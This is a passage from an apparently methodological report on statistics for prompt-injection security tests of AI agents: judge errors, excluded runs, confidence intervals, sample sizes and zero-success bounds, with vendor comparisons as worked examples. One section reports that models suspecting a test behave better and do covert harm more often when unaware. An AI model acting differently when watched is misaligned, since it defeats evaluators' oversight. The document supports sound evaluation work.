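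In a real test, the error rates are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a set of cases that people have labelled, but a small set gives imprecise estimates. Suppose people check 50 failed attacks and find that the judge marked one as a success, which suggests an FPR of 2%. If the judge correctly identifies 90% of real successes and the measured success rate is 3%, the corrected rate is 1.1%. But one error in 50 would also be unsurprising if the true FPR were 0.5% or 5%, and the corrected rate would then be 2.8% or −2.4%, respectively. A negative success rate is impossible, and the two positive rates differ by more than many of the gaps that vendors advertise.

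The correction also becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because dividing by a TPR − FPR close to zero magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured TPR − FPR, which ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect judge, for language models grading exam answers. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model but only 0.09 on answers from another.

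Measuring the judge's errors on one system and using them to correct both results saves labelling costs but can make the comparison less accurate. Using system A's error rates for system B would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73%, which would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. In Fiedler's biology data, this shortcut produced a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler found another method, PPI++, more stable in simulations. It starts from people's verdicts on a sample of each model's outputs and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts on the rest.

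Testers can show how uncertain their error rates are by reporting them as counts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, reports that its automated judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs of comments and 91 of 94 non-matching ones. Its final ranges include the uncertainty in those counts.

If an agent test produces few successes, people can read every run that the judge counted as a success and remove the false positives. They can then read a random sample of the remaining runs to estimate how many successes the judge missed. When the judge reports no successes, only the second step applies. The UK AI Security Institute similarly checked a program that detects cheating by AI models against cases that people had found by hand. Because the program may still miss some cases, the institute describes the results as lower bounds.

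### Runs that do not test resistance

Even a perfect judge can give a misleading result if no attack reached the agent. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, a software fault kept 39 of the 43 attacks from reaching the agent, but the benchmark still counted them as attacks. Zero successes in 720 attempts is evidence of resistance only to the extent that the attacks reached the agent.

Malla and Siby show how much this can matter. In one test, they recorded whether each agent reached the hostile content. They labelled a run inconclusive if the agent neither reached it nor warned the user. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

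| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 72 | 72 |
| Inconclusive runs | 0 | 15 |
| Successful attacks | 46 | 44 |
| Success rate, all runs | 64% | 61% |
| Success rate, exposed runs | 64% | 77% |
| Success rate if every inconclusive run had been a success | 64% | 82% |

GPT-5.2 looks slightly more secure if the tester counts the inconclusive runs as resisted, but clearly less secure if the tester leaves them out. The last row gives the worst case. Including it in a report lets readers see whether the ranking depends on how the tester treated the inconclusive runs.

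An agent may avoid hostile content because it recognises the danger, so some runs without exposure should still count. In another test by Malla and Siby, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the main hostile page, and in 92% of runs it warned about the suspicious request first. They counted those runs as successful defences.

Technical failures can also make an agent look more secure than it is. Bounite and Iklassov accidentally ran a popular benchmark, Agent Security Bench, with settings that made the server reject all 400 requests. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, although no request had reached the model. They also found a partial version of this fault when a defence put markers around the user's task. For one model, the software rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases with the defence, compared with 4 without it. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence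 raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. The benchmark's reported rates, 30.5% without the defence and 30.0% with it, made the defence appear to have no effect.

Bounite and Iklassov therefore add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for crashes, rejected requests and runs cut off before the agent acted. Testers have to consider the threat model before using this verdict. One of Malla and Siby's attacks aimed to crash the agent system, so a crash in that test meant the attack had succeeded. An attack might also cause a timeout, so testers have to check timeouts in the same way.

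Li and colleagues treat a defended run as invalid if the defence was supposed to act but the software never called it. They record the numbers of valid runs, invalid runs and technical failures alongside each rate.

Some agents encounter the attack but are not capable enough to carry it out. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks that required a tool, and one model failed all ten. Shaw classifies that model's security as unmeasurable, since an agent that cannot send an email for its user cannot send one for an attacker either. Malla and Siby found a subtler case in the logs of GPT agents working in teams. In 22 of 26 failed attacks, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed.

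A defence may also stop attacks by making the agent passive. Bounite and Iklassov tested a warning added to the task and found that 76 of the 110 attacks it stopped against one model ended without the agent using any tool. The attack success rate also fell from 32.8% to 11.9% in runs where that agent still acted, so the warning improved resistance. The markers lowered the overall attack success rate against another model, Qwen3.5-9B, without improving its resistance. The agent acted in 44% of cases instead of 81%, and when it acted, attacks succeeded about as often as before.

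An attack may fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying it out. Whether that should count as security depends on what is being estimated. A customer who installs the product exactly as tested is still protected. But a claim that the agent resists manipulation needs evidence from runs in which it could have carried out the attack, and the protection may disappear when the vendor makes the agent more capable.

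### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported experiments in which models did covert harm more often when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less often when researchers added it.

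This evidence concerns models that misbehave on their own initiative, so it applies only indirectly to attacks by outsiders. Still, a model that recognises a test may treat its inputs more cautiously. If so, the measured attack success rate will be too low, and a comparison will favour whichever configuration recognises tests more often.

Testers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this catches only some cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites British government tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A report that gave only the disclosure rate would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

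A tester can report how often each configuration mentioned that it might be being tested, whether the full reasoning or only a summary was available, and the attack success rates for runs with and without such a mention. A difference between those rates may not be caused by the model's suspicion, because a scenario that looks artificial might both arouse suspicion and be easier to resist. Changing the model's awareness of being tested directly and repeating the attacks gives better evidence, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which Apollo Research argues outside evaluators should have. A firm that compares two companies' products might get this access from only one of them, and should say so if it does.

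### What to report

For each configuration, a report should state:

- **The judge.** This includes the definition of success, the rule or the judge model's version and instructions, and the treatment of partial successes.
- **The judge's errors.** Counts of missed successes and false positives, measured on that configuration's own runs, are more useful than a single accuracy figure.
- **The human check.** Readers need to know how many runs people read, how the tester chose them, how often the people disagreed, and whether they knew which product they were judging.
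- **The runs.** The report should give the number started, the number in which the agent met the attack, and the number excluded for each reason, along with the success rate before and after exclusions.
- **Test awareness.** The report should say how the tester looked for it and how often it appeared, or that nobody looked.

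## Confidence intervals for the difference between two configurations

Once a judge has ruled on every attempt, the tester has a count of successes for each configuration. If Trajectory Labs ran its 72 scenarios against Codex again, it would probably not count exactly 42 successes, because agents make random choices as they work. With 72 newly written scenarios, the count might differ more. A confidence interval is a range around the measured success rate that shows how much chance could have affected it. According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), people who test language models usually publish one number per model and call the higher one better. Anthropic published no intervals for the August comparison.

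### What an interval means

If testers repeated an entire test many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside their one interval. That reading describes a Bayesian credible interval, which also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. The two intervals are nearly the same when there is plenty of data and the starting assumption is neutral, so the confusion usually does little harm.

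The interval does not account for every kind of error. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks, the whole interval shifts down, and running more attempts only narrows it around the wrong value.

### Why the interval belongs on the difference

The difference between two configurations can be statistically significant even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. Readers often compare configurations by checking for overlap, and may wrongly conclude that a test found no real difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 720 independent attempts succeed against one configuration and 22 of 720 against another. The separate 95% intervals for the success rates overlap, at 4.1% to 7.5% and 2.0% to 4.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

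The two methods disagree because errors partly cancel. For the true rates to be equal, chance would have to push one measured rate up and the other down, each by a fair amount, and that is less likely than either happening alone. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, therefore combines as

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

which is always smaller than SE_A + SE_B. Checking for overlap amounts to using the larger sum. An interval for the difference also shows how big the advantage might be. A gap of 0.4 points and one of 4.7 points could lead a buyer to different decisions.

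### Small samples and rates near zero

The textbook interval for a success rate p̂ measured over n attempts is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. Attack success rates are often too low for the formula to work. With no successes, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that no attack could ever succeed. With one to three successes in 720 attempts, the lower limit is negative.

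Bowyer and colleagues checked the formula on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the formula is more accurate for those than for the rates in most security tests. If the true attack success rate is 0.5%, a test of 100 attempts will have no successes 61% of the time, and the formula will then give an interval of zero width at zero.

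The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and for each candidate rate it uses the standard error which that rate implies. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, does not use a bell curve. For 42 successes in 720 attempts, its lower limit is the true rate at which 42 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which 42 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

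| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 720 | 4.1% to 7.5% | 4.3% to 7.8% | 4.2% to 7.8% |
| 2 of 720 | −0.1% to 0.7% | 0.1% to 1.0% | 0.03% to 1.0% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Either is a reasonable choice for a security report. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, gives exact intervals for its agent results. For the difference between two rates, Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Newcombe that combines two Wilson intervals. That method produced the earlier interval of 0.4 to 4.7 points.

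### Ten runs of one scenario

All the intervals so far assume that the attempts are independent. The attempts in the August comparison were not, because Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. An attack that works once against an agent will probably work against it again in the same scenario, so the tenth run adds less information than a new scenario would.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios and not from run to run. At ρ = 0, a repeated run is as informative as a new scenario. At ρ = 1, all ten runs have the same outcome and count as one. For *m* runs of each scenario, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

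design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten runs and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 720 / 5.5 = 131 independent ones. For Codex's 5.83%, the normal interval widens from about 4–7.5% to about 2–10%, and the Wilson interval widens from 4.3–7.8% to about 3–11%.

Nobody outside the test knows the real ρ, but 0.5 is plausible. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question in two benchmarks and found ρ values from 0.30 to 0.77. Those were ordinary research and reasoning tasks, and ρ may be different for attacks. Even a small ρ matters when a tester repeats each scenario many times. In the Opus 5 coding test described earlier, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, a ρ of only 0.05 would make the 8,000 attempts equivalent to about 730 independent ones.

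This adjustment is easy to forget. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend an interval formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if all of them were independent, although they explain a few paragraphs later why they are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of the adjustment on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error three times as large.

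The design effect comes from survey sampling. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well it works for language models, using school maths problems, many of which were variants of the same template. When 100 problems came from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. After Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot questions and widened the intervals to match, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The same correction was too small when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, and the intervals then contained the true score as little as 76% of the time. A vendor who reports the risk from an attacker who tries repeatedly therefore can't assume that this correction is enough.

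Qiu's result may also apply to the 72 scenarios. If Trajectory Labs built them from, say, eight simulated websites or eight basic attacks, the scenarios are clustered too, and the intervals above are still too narrow. Anthropic does not say how many distinct sources there were. If there were very few, resampling the published results would not fix the problem. In Qiu's tests on coding tasks, intervals made by resampling whole code repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

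For a fixed number of attempts, adding scenarios usually reduces the standard error more than adding runs per scenario. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if scenarios vary five times as much as runs do, 100 scenarios run four times each give a 68% smaller standard error than ten scenarios run 40 times each. But writing a new scenario takes more work than repeating an existing one, and testers need repeated runs anyway if they want to know what a persistent attacker can do.

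### Five scenarios or forty-two

If results were reported for each scenario, readers could estimate ρ instead of guessing it. Codex's 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios (four in which every attempt succeeded and one in which two did) or as many as 42. The success rate is 5.83% either way, but its confidence interval would be much wider if the successes came from only five scenarios.

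No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, so every scenario in which the two products differed went against Codex. A sign test gives the p-value, which here is the probability of a result at least this one-sided if each of those scenarios had been equally likely to go against either product. For five scenarios, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. For 42 scenarios, it is less than one in a trillion. A test that takes the size of each difference into account cannot give a smaller p-value in the five-scenario case, because there are only 32 ways to assign signs to five differences.

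Six scenarios would be enough to bring the p-value down to 0.03. The conclusion that Codex did worse is therefore fairly safe under most distributions of the successes, but the published percentages can't rule out one that wouldn't support it.

In the five-scenario case, the uncertainty is about how the agents would compare on other scenarios, since an attack that works ten times out of ten on one agent and never on the other is hardly a fluke. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in it. Codex was clearly easier to hijack on these 72 scenarios, however the successes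 were spread. If only five of them revealed any difference, it is less certain that Codex would be easier to hijack on another 72 scenarios of the same kind.

The interval for benchmark accuracy treats the scenarios as fixed and covers only the variation between runs. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also allow for the choice of scenarios. NIST's announcement *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Security claims almost always concern generalized accuracy.

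### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other sciences that separates the strength of each system from the difficulty of each item. In its simplest form, adapted to attacks, it would be

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_i + b_j,

where p_ij is the chance that an attempt at scenario *j* succeeds against configuration *i*. The number a_i describes how vulnerable the configuration is, and b_j how much easier or harder the scenario is than average. The analyst treats the b_j as a random sample from a wider population of scenarios, which is what allows a conclusion about scenarios outside the test.

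Keller and colleagues applied the mixed model to results from 22 AI models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. It also separated variation between runs of the same question from variation between questions, which an average hides. Models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, but NIST reports that on one set their results varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. In a security test, the equivalent would be the difference between a few attacks that always work and many that work occasionally.

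The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a scenario that is hard for the attacker against one product is equally hard against the other, which may not hold for products from different companies with different weaknesses. An analyst can add terms to allow for this, but estimating them takes more data. If no attack succeeds against a configuration, the model can't settle on a value for a_i, because the fit keeps improving as a_i falls. Bayesian versions solve this by assuming in advance which values are plausible, and the report should state that assumption.

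### Paired comparisons

When both configurations face the same scenarios, a tester can pair their results by scenario and compare each pair. Much of the variation in difficulty then cancels, because a hard scenario tends to be hard for both. This makes the estimated difference more precise without extra runs. In one of Miller's worked examples, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

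McNemar's test is the standard method for results with only two outcomes. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers illustrates it because each dangerous command received two verdicts, one from a tester and one from auto mode. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked, so readers can calculate by subtraction how many commands both sides blocked and how many neither did.

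| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The 247 commands on which both sides agreed give no reason to prefer either, so McNemar's test uses only the other 806. If auto mode and the testers were equally good, those 806 should divide about evenly. They divided 800 to 6. The test statistic is

(|800 − 6| − 1)² / (800 + 6) = 780,

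and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The paired interval for the difference in block rates is about 73 to 78 percentage points.

Pairing barely narrowed the interval compared with an unpaired calculation. The testers and the classifier showed little agreement on which commands were dangerous, so pairing had little shared variation to remove. The interval may be too narrow, as with repeated scenarios, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same one, auto mode's verdicts on it were not independent. With a gap of 75 points, the interval would still exclude zero after a large correction, but it would be wider.

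McNemar's test does not fit the August comparison directly, because there is no reason to match the third run against Claude with the third run against Codex. The tester can instead calculate the difference in success rates within each scenario and treat the 72 differences as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √72 is the standard error of the average difference, and it accounts for both the pairing and the repeated runs. For Codex against Opus 5, this would give an interval of 4.7 to 7.0 points if the successes came from 42 scenarios and 0.5 to 11.2 points if they came from five. The second interval excludes zero although the sign test did not reach significance, which suggests that the normal approximation is unreliable with only five non-zero differences. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in paired tests of up to 100 questions and recommend a paired Bayesian method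 for tests of that size.

*ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents that ask users to clarify their requests, is an example agent researchers can follow. It reports differences in percentage points with paired confidence intervals and exact McNemar tests.

### What the August numbers support

The August results allow three comparisons, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The intervals below use Newcombe's method and counts inferred from Anthropic's percentages. They don't account for the pairing because results for each scenario aren't available, so they are probably wider than necessary for a given ρ.

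| Comparison | Difference in attack success rate | 95% interval, independent attempts | 95% interval, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review minus Claude Opus 5 auto mode | 5.8 points | 4.3 to 7.8 | 1.8 to 11.2 |
| Codex Full Access minus Codex Auto-review | 13.2 points | 9.9 to 16.6 | 5.3 to 21.3 |
| Claude bypassPermissions minus Claude auto mode | 0.09 points | −0.10 to 0.34 | −0.9 to 1.1 |

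The last row needs the most inference. If Anthropic's average of 0.09% covers the same three models as the auto mode result, with 720 attempts each, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 for auto mode. If auto mode made no difference, both successes would occur in the same configuration half the time, so the p-value is 0.5.

Anthropic presented this comparison as illustrating "the power of this defense-in-depth approach". The test doesn't statistically support that claim, but it also doesn't show that auto mode is useless, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. The same experiment is much better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut successful attacks on Codex from 137 to 42.

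### Miller's recommendations

Miller, who works at Anthropic, made five recommendations in 2024 for anyone testing language models:

- Calculate standard errors with the central limit theorem.
- Use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups.
- Reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question, or by using the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers.
- Compare two models by their paired differences on each question.
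- Work out in advance whether the test is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

Most of this applies to agent security, with some changes. Bowyer and colleagues' objection to the first recommendation is especially serious for attack success rates, which are often close to zero. The answer probabilities in the third recommendation don't help with an agent that works through many steps, and Miller limits the method to tests in which the model answers immediately. Repeated sampling still helps. Miller calculates that if questions are evenly spread from easy to hard, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

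Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier results. This can make the score less precise or shift it up or down. For an agent, it would also mean testing a different configuration from the one customers use.

Miller's suggested layout for reporting results would suit a security comparison well. It puts the number of questions and clusters beside each score, with the standard error in brackets below the score. A separate table gives the paired difference, its interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. Using this layout for the August comparison would add only a few numbers to those Anthropic published.

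### Many comparisons at once

A leaderboard with nine models contains 36 pairs. If all nine were equally secure and an analyst compared every pair at the 5% level, the analyst would expect one or two pairs to show a significant difference by chance. The usual remedy is Holm's correction. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and stops declaring differences at the first product above 0.05.

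Chandrahas applied this to a published comparison of nine older models on a test of 14,042 general-knowledge questions, far more than most security tests have. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired analysis of individual answers might have confirmed some of those three gaps.

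Rankings of resistance to prompt injection can also depend on differences small enough to be chance. The system card passage that Schneier quotes calls Opus 5 "the most robust model evaluated" because attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even if each rate came from 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, which includes zero. The best model from another company had a much higher rate, 16.5%, so the leaderboard supports a claim that the leading Claude models did better than the rest, but the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

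In a close comparison, the model with the lowest measured rate also tends to look better than it is, because it was probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and finds that correcting the scores reduces the exaggeration but doesn't make near-ties easier to rank. In one example, two models have true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, and the worse model would come out ahead about 42% of the time.

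Papers on defences also make many comparisons. Li and colleagues report that their defence had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, even though the comparisons share models and tasks and so are not independent. But the lowest rate in a comparison may not be significantly lower than the others, and a reader interested in one attack needs the interval for that attack. The number of comparisons matters just as much when a vendor publishes only the favourable ones, because readers who see only three comparisons cannot correct for 79.

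One honest way to publish a ranking is to give each model a range of places. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes how to build these ranges from paired tests with Holm's correction. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. If the test finds no significant difference between two models, both might be listed as "1st to 2nd". These ranges assume that the tester analyses the results once. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) points out that the error guarantees of methods designed for a fixed amount of data don't hold when people keep checking a ranking as results come in. A leaderboard that updates every week therefore needs wider ranges than a single test with the same data.

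## How many attempts are needed, and what zero successes show

A confidence interval shows how precise a result is after a test. Testers can also estimate the precision beforehand, while they can still plan more attempts. This matters most for very low or zero attack success rates, because those take the most attempts to establish.

### Statistical power

The power of a test is the chance that it finds a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which leaves a one in five chance of missing the difference. The tester also has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) stress in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons, that a statistician cannot make this choice, because it depends on what matters clinically. For an agent, the choice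 depends on how much a successful attack would harm the user.

Suppose attacks succeed at true rates p₁ and p₂, and the tester makes *n* independent attempts against each configuration. If the rates were equal, the measured difference would vary around zero with a standard error of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n), where p̄ is the average rate. It counts as significant when it is more than 1.96 of these standard errors from zero. If the rates differ, the measured difference varies around p₁ − p₂ instead, with a standard error of √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). It passes the significance threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.84 of these standard errors below p₁ − p₂. The true difference must therefore equal the sum of the two distances, and solving for *n* gives

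n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007) calculate in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* that comparing rates of 10% and 5% requires 433 patients per group. With less rounding, the answer is 435. The table applies the formula to lower rates, and its last two columns show the effects of clustering and pairing.

| True rates | Independent attempts per configuration | Attempts per configuration, ten runs per scenario, ρ = 0.5 | Shared scenarios, one attempt each, paired analysis |
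|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 435 | about 2,400 (240 scenarios) | 155 to 438 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,319 | about 12,800 (1,280 scenarios) | 783 to 2,321 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,511 | about 129,000 (12,900 scenarios) | 7,847 to 23,513 |

One rate is half the other in every row, but the last row requires over 50 times as many attempts as the first. Detecting the difference depends mainly on the number of successes, which is roughly the same in each row (65 to 71 in total across both configurations). A vendor that has already cut its attack success rate tenfold therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to show that it has since halved the rate.

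If the 720 attempts per configuration in the August comparison had been independent, the comparison would have had 80% power to distinguish Codex's 5.8% rate from a rate of about 2.8%. If the attempts were correlated with ρ = 0.5, power would have reached about 80% only if the other configuration's true rate was zero.

The clustered column multiplies the first column by the design effect of 5.5. More runs per scenario would not help much, because the number of scenarios needed cannot fall below ρ times the number of independent attempts, or about 220 in the first row. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the answers per question from one to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By Miller's formula, no number of answers could bring it below 6.6.

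When both configurations face the same scenarios, the sample size depends on *d*, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds against exactly one of them. With Δ for the difference in rates, the formula that *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses to compare two medical tests is

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²)]² / Δ².

The smallest possible *d* is Δ, which occurs when every attack that succeeds against the more secure configuration also succeeds against the other. If the two configurations' results are unrelated, *d* is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives as the upper end of the range. Pairing can therefore cut the number of scenarios needed to about a third, or not reduce it at all. The prompt injection study *ASPI* used 728 matched cases, which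 is enough for the first row of the table but slightly too few for the second, even in the best case.

Small agent studies often lack the power to detect differences that would matter to users. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared attacks that succeeded 60% and 25% of the time, with 20 runs of each, and the 35-point gap just missed significance (p = 0.054). About 28 runs of each would have given 80% power to detect a gap that size. With 40 runs per condition, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) had only a 21% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate from zero, and it advises caution about its null results for partial defences. In medicine, Bhandari and colleagues cite a review of 70 trials from leading journals that had found no significant effect; 68% of those trials had less than 80% power.

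If a large enough test is impossible, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power of the largest feasible one, pooling samples with other centres, or choosing an outcome that occurs more often. Agent testers could pool results if they agreed on a success criterion. They could also count partial compromises as successes, but that would change the quantity being estimated.

### Zero successes and the rule of three

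If attacks succeed at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none succeed in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when other surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 30 such operations could rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

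For Anthropic's result of 0 successes in 720 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%, if all the attempts were independent. If the ten runs of a scenario always have the same outcome, only the 72 scenarios count, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The higher bound requires no assumption about the runs. None of the 72 scenarios was breached in ten attempts, so if they are a random sample, fewer than about 4% of all such scenarios would be breached in ten attempts, and the success rate of a single attempt can't be higher than that. Pooling the three Claude models' 2,160 attempts, none of which succeeded, would not lower this bound, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

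These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is on one side. The two-sided intervals in the previous section would end slightly higher, at 0.5% and 5%.

An upper bound is a poor basis for ranking configurations because it depends on the size of the test. Suppose one configuration resists all 100 attempts and another fails in 10 of 1,000. The first has an upper bound of 3% and the second has a measured rate of 1%, so someone comparing those figures would conclude that the configuration nobody breached is less secure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons using the rule of three can mix methods in this way and become incoherent. An interval for the difference between the two failure rates avoids the problem.

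The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode worked in most of a handful of runs. That does not contradict a bound of 0.4% or 4%, because the attack did not come from the same population as the 72 scenarios. More attempts of the same kind would lower the bound but would not make it more relevant to a different attack.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

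Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible harm rates, an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, usually half as high. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For zero harmful outcomes in *n* independent trials, it is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds that the elevated rate is the true one by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. To get the ratio down to a required value τ, the tester needs

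n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u(1 − r)),

where r = p_s/p_u. The choice of τ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule gives τ = 0.01.

The table shows two cases for a test with 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. Both assume a 50% chance, before the test, that the elevated rate is the true one.

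| | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result if the elevated rate is true | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Chance of the elevated rate after a clean result | 7% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio of exactly one harmful outcome | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| Chance of the elevated rate after exactly one | 13% | 61% |
| Trials needed to cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 |
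| Trials needed to cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 |

Zero successes are strong evidence against an elevated attack success rate of 1%, but very weak evidence against one of 0.1%, because a system with that rate would still produce zero successes more than half the time.

The same formula gives the lowest rate that a test of limited size can say anything useful about. If nobody can afford more than N trials, a clean result can reach the required likelihood ratio only for elevated rates above roughly

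p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only for elevated rates above about 1.4 in 100,000 (p_min). Kaur argues that developers should stop using larger benchmarks to try to certify the absence of rarer harms, and should rely on other kinds of evidence. Agent scenarios cost more to run than single prompts, so p_min is higher for agents in practice. With 720 independent attempts, a clean result can cut the odds tenfold only for elevated rates above about 0.64%.

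Kaur also calculates when one harmful outcome tells a tester more than a clean result would. The two carry equal weight at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which for 520 trials is 0.13%, or one in 750. Below that rate a single failure is the stronger evidence, and above it the clean result is.

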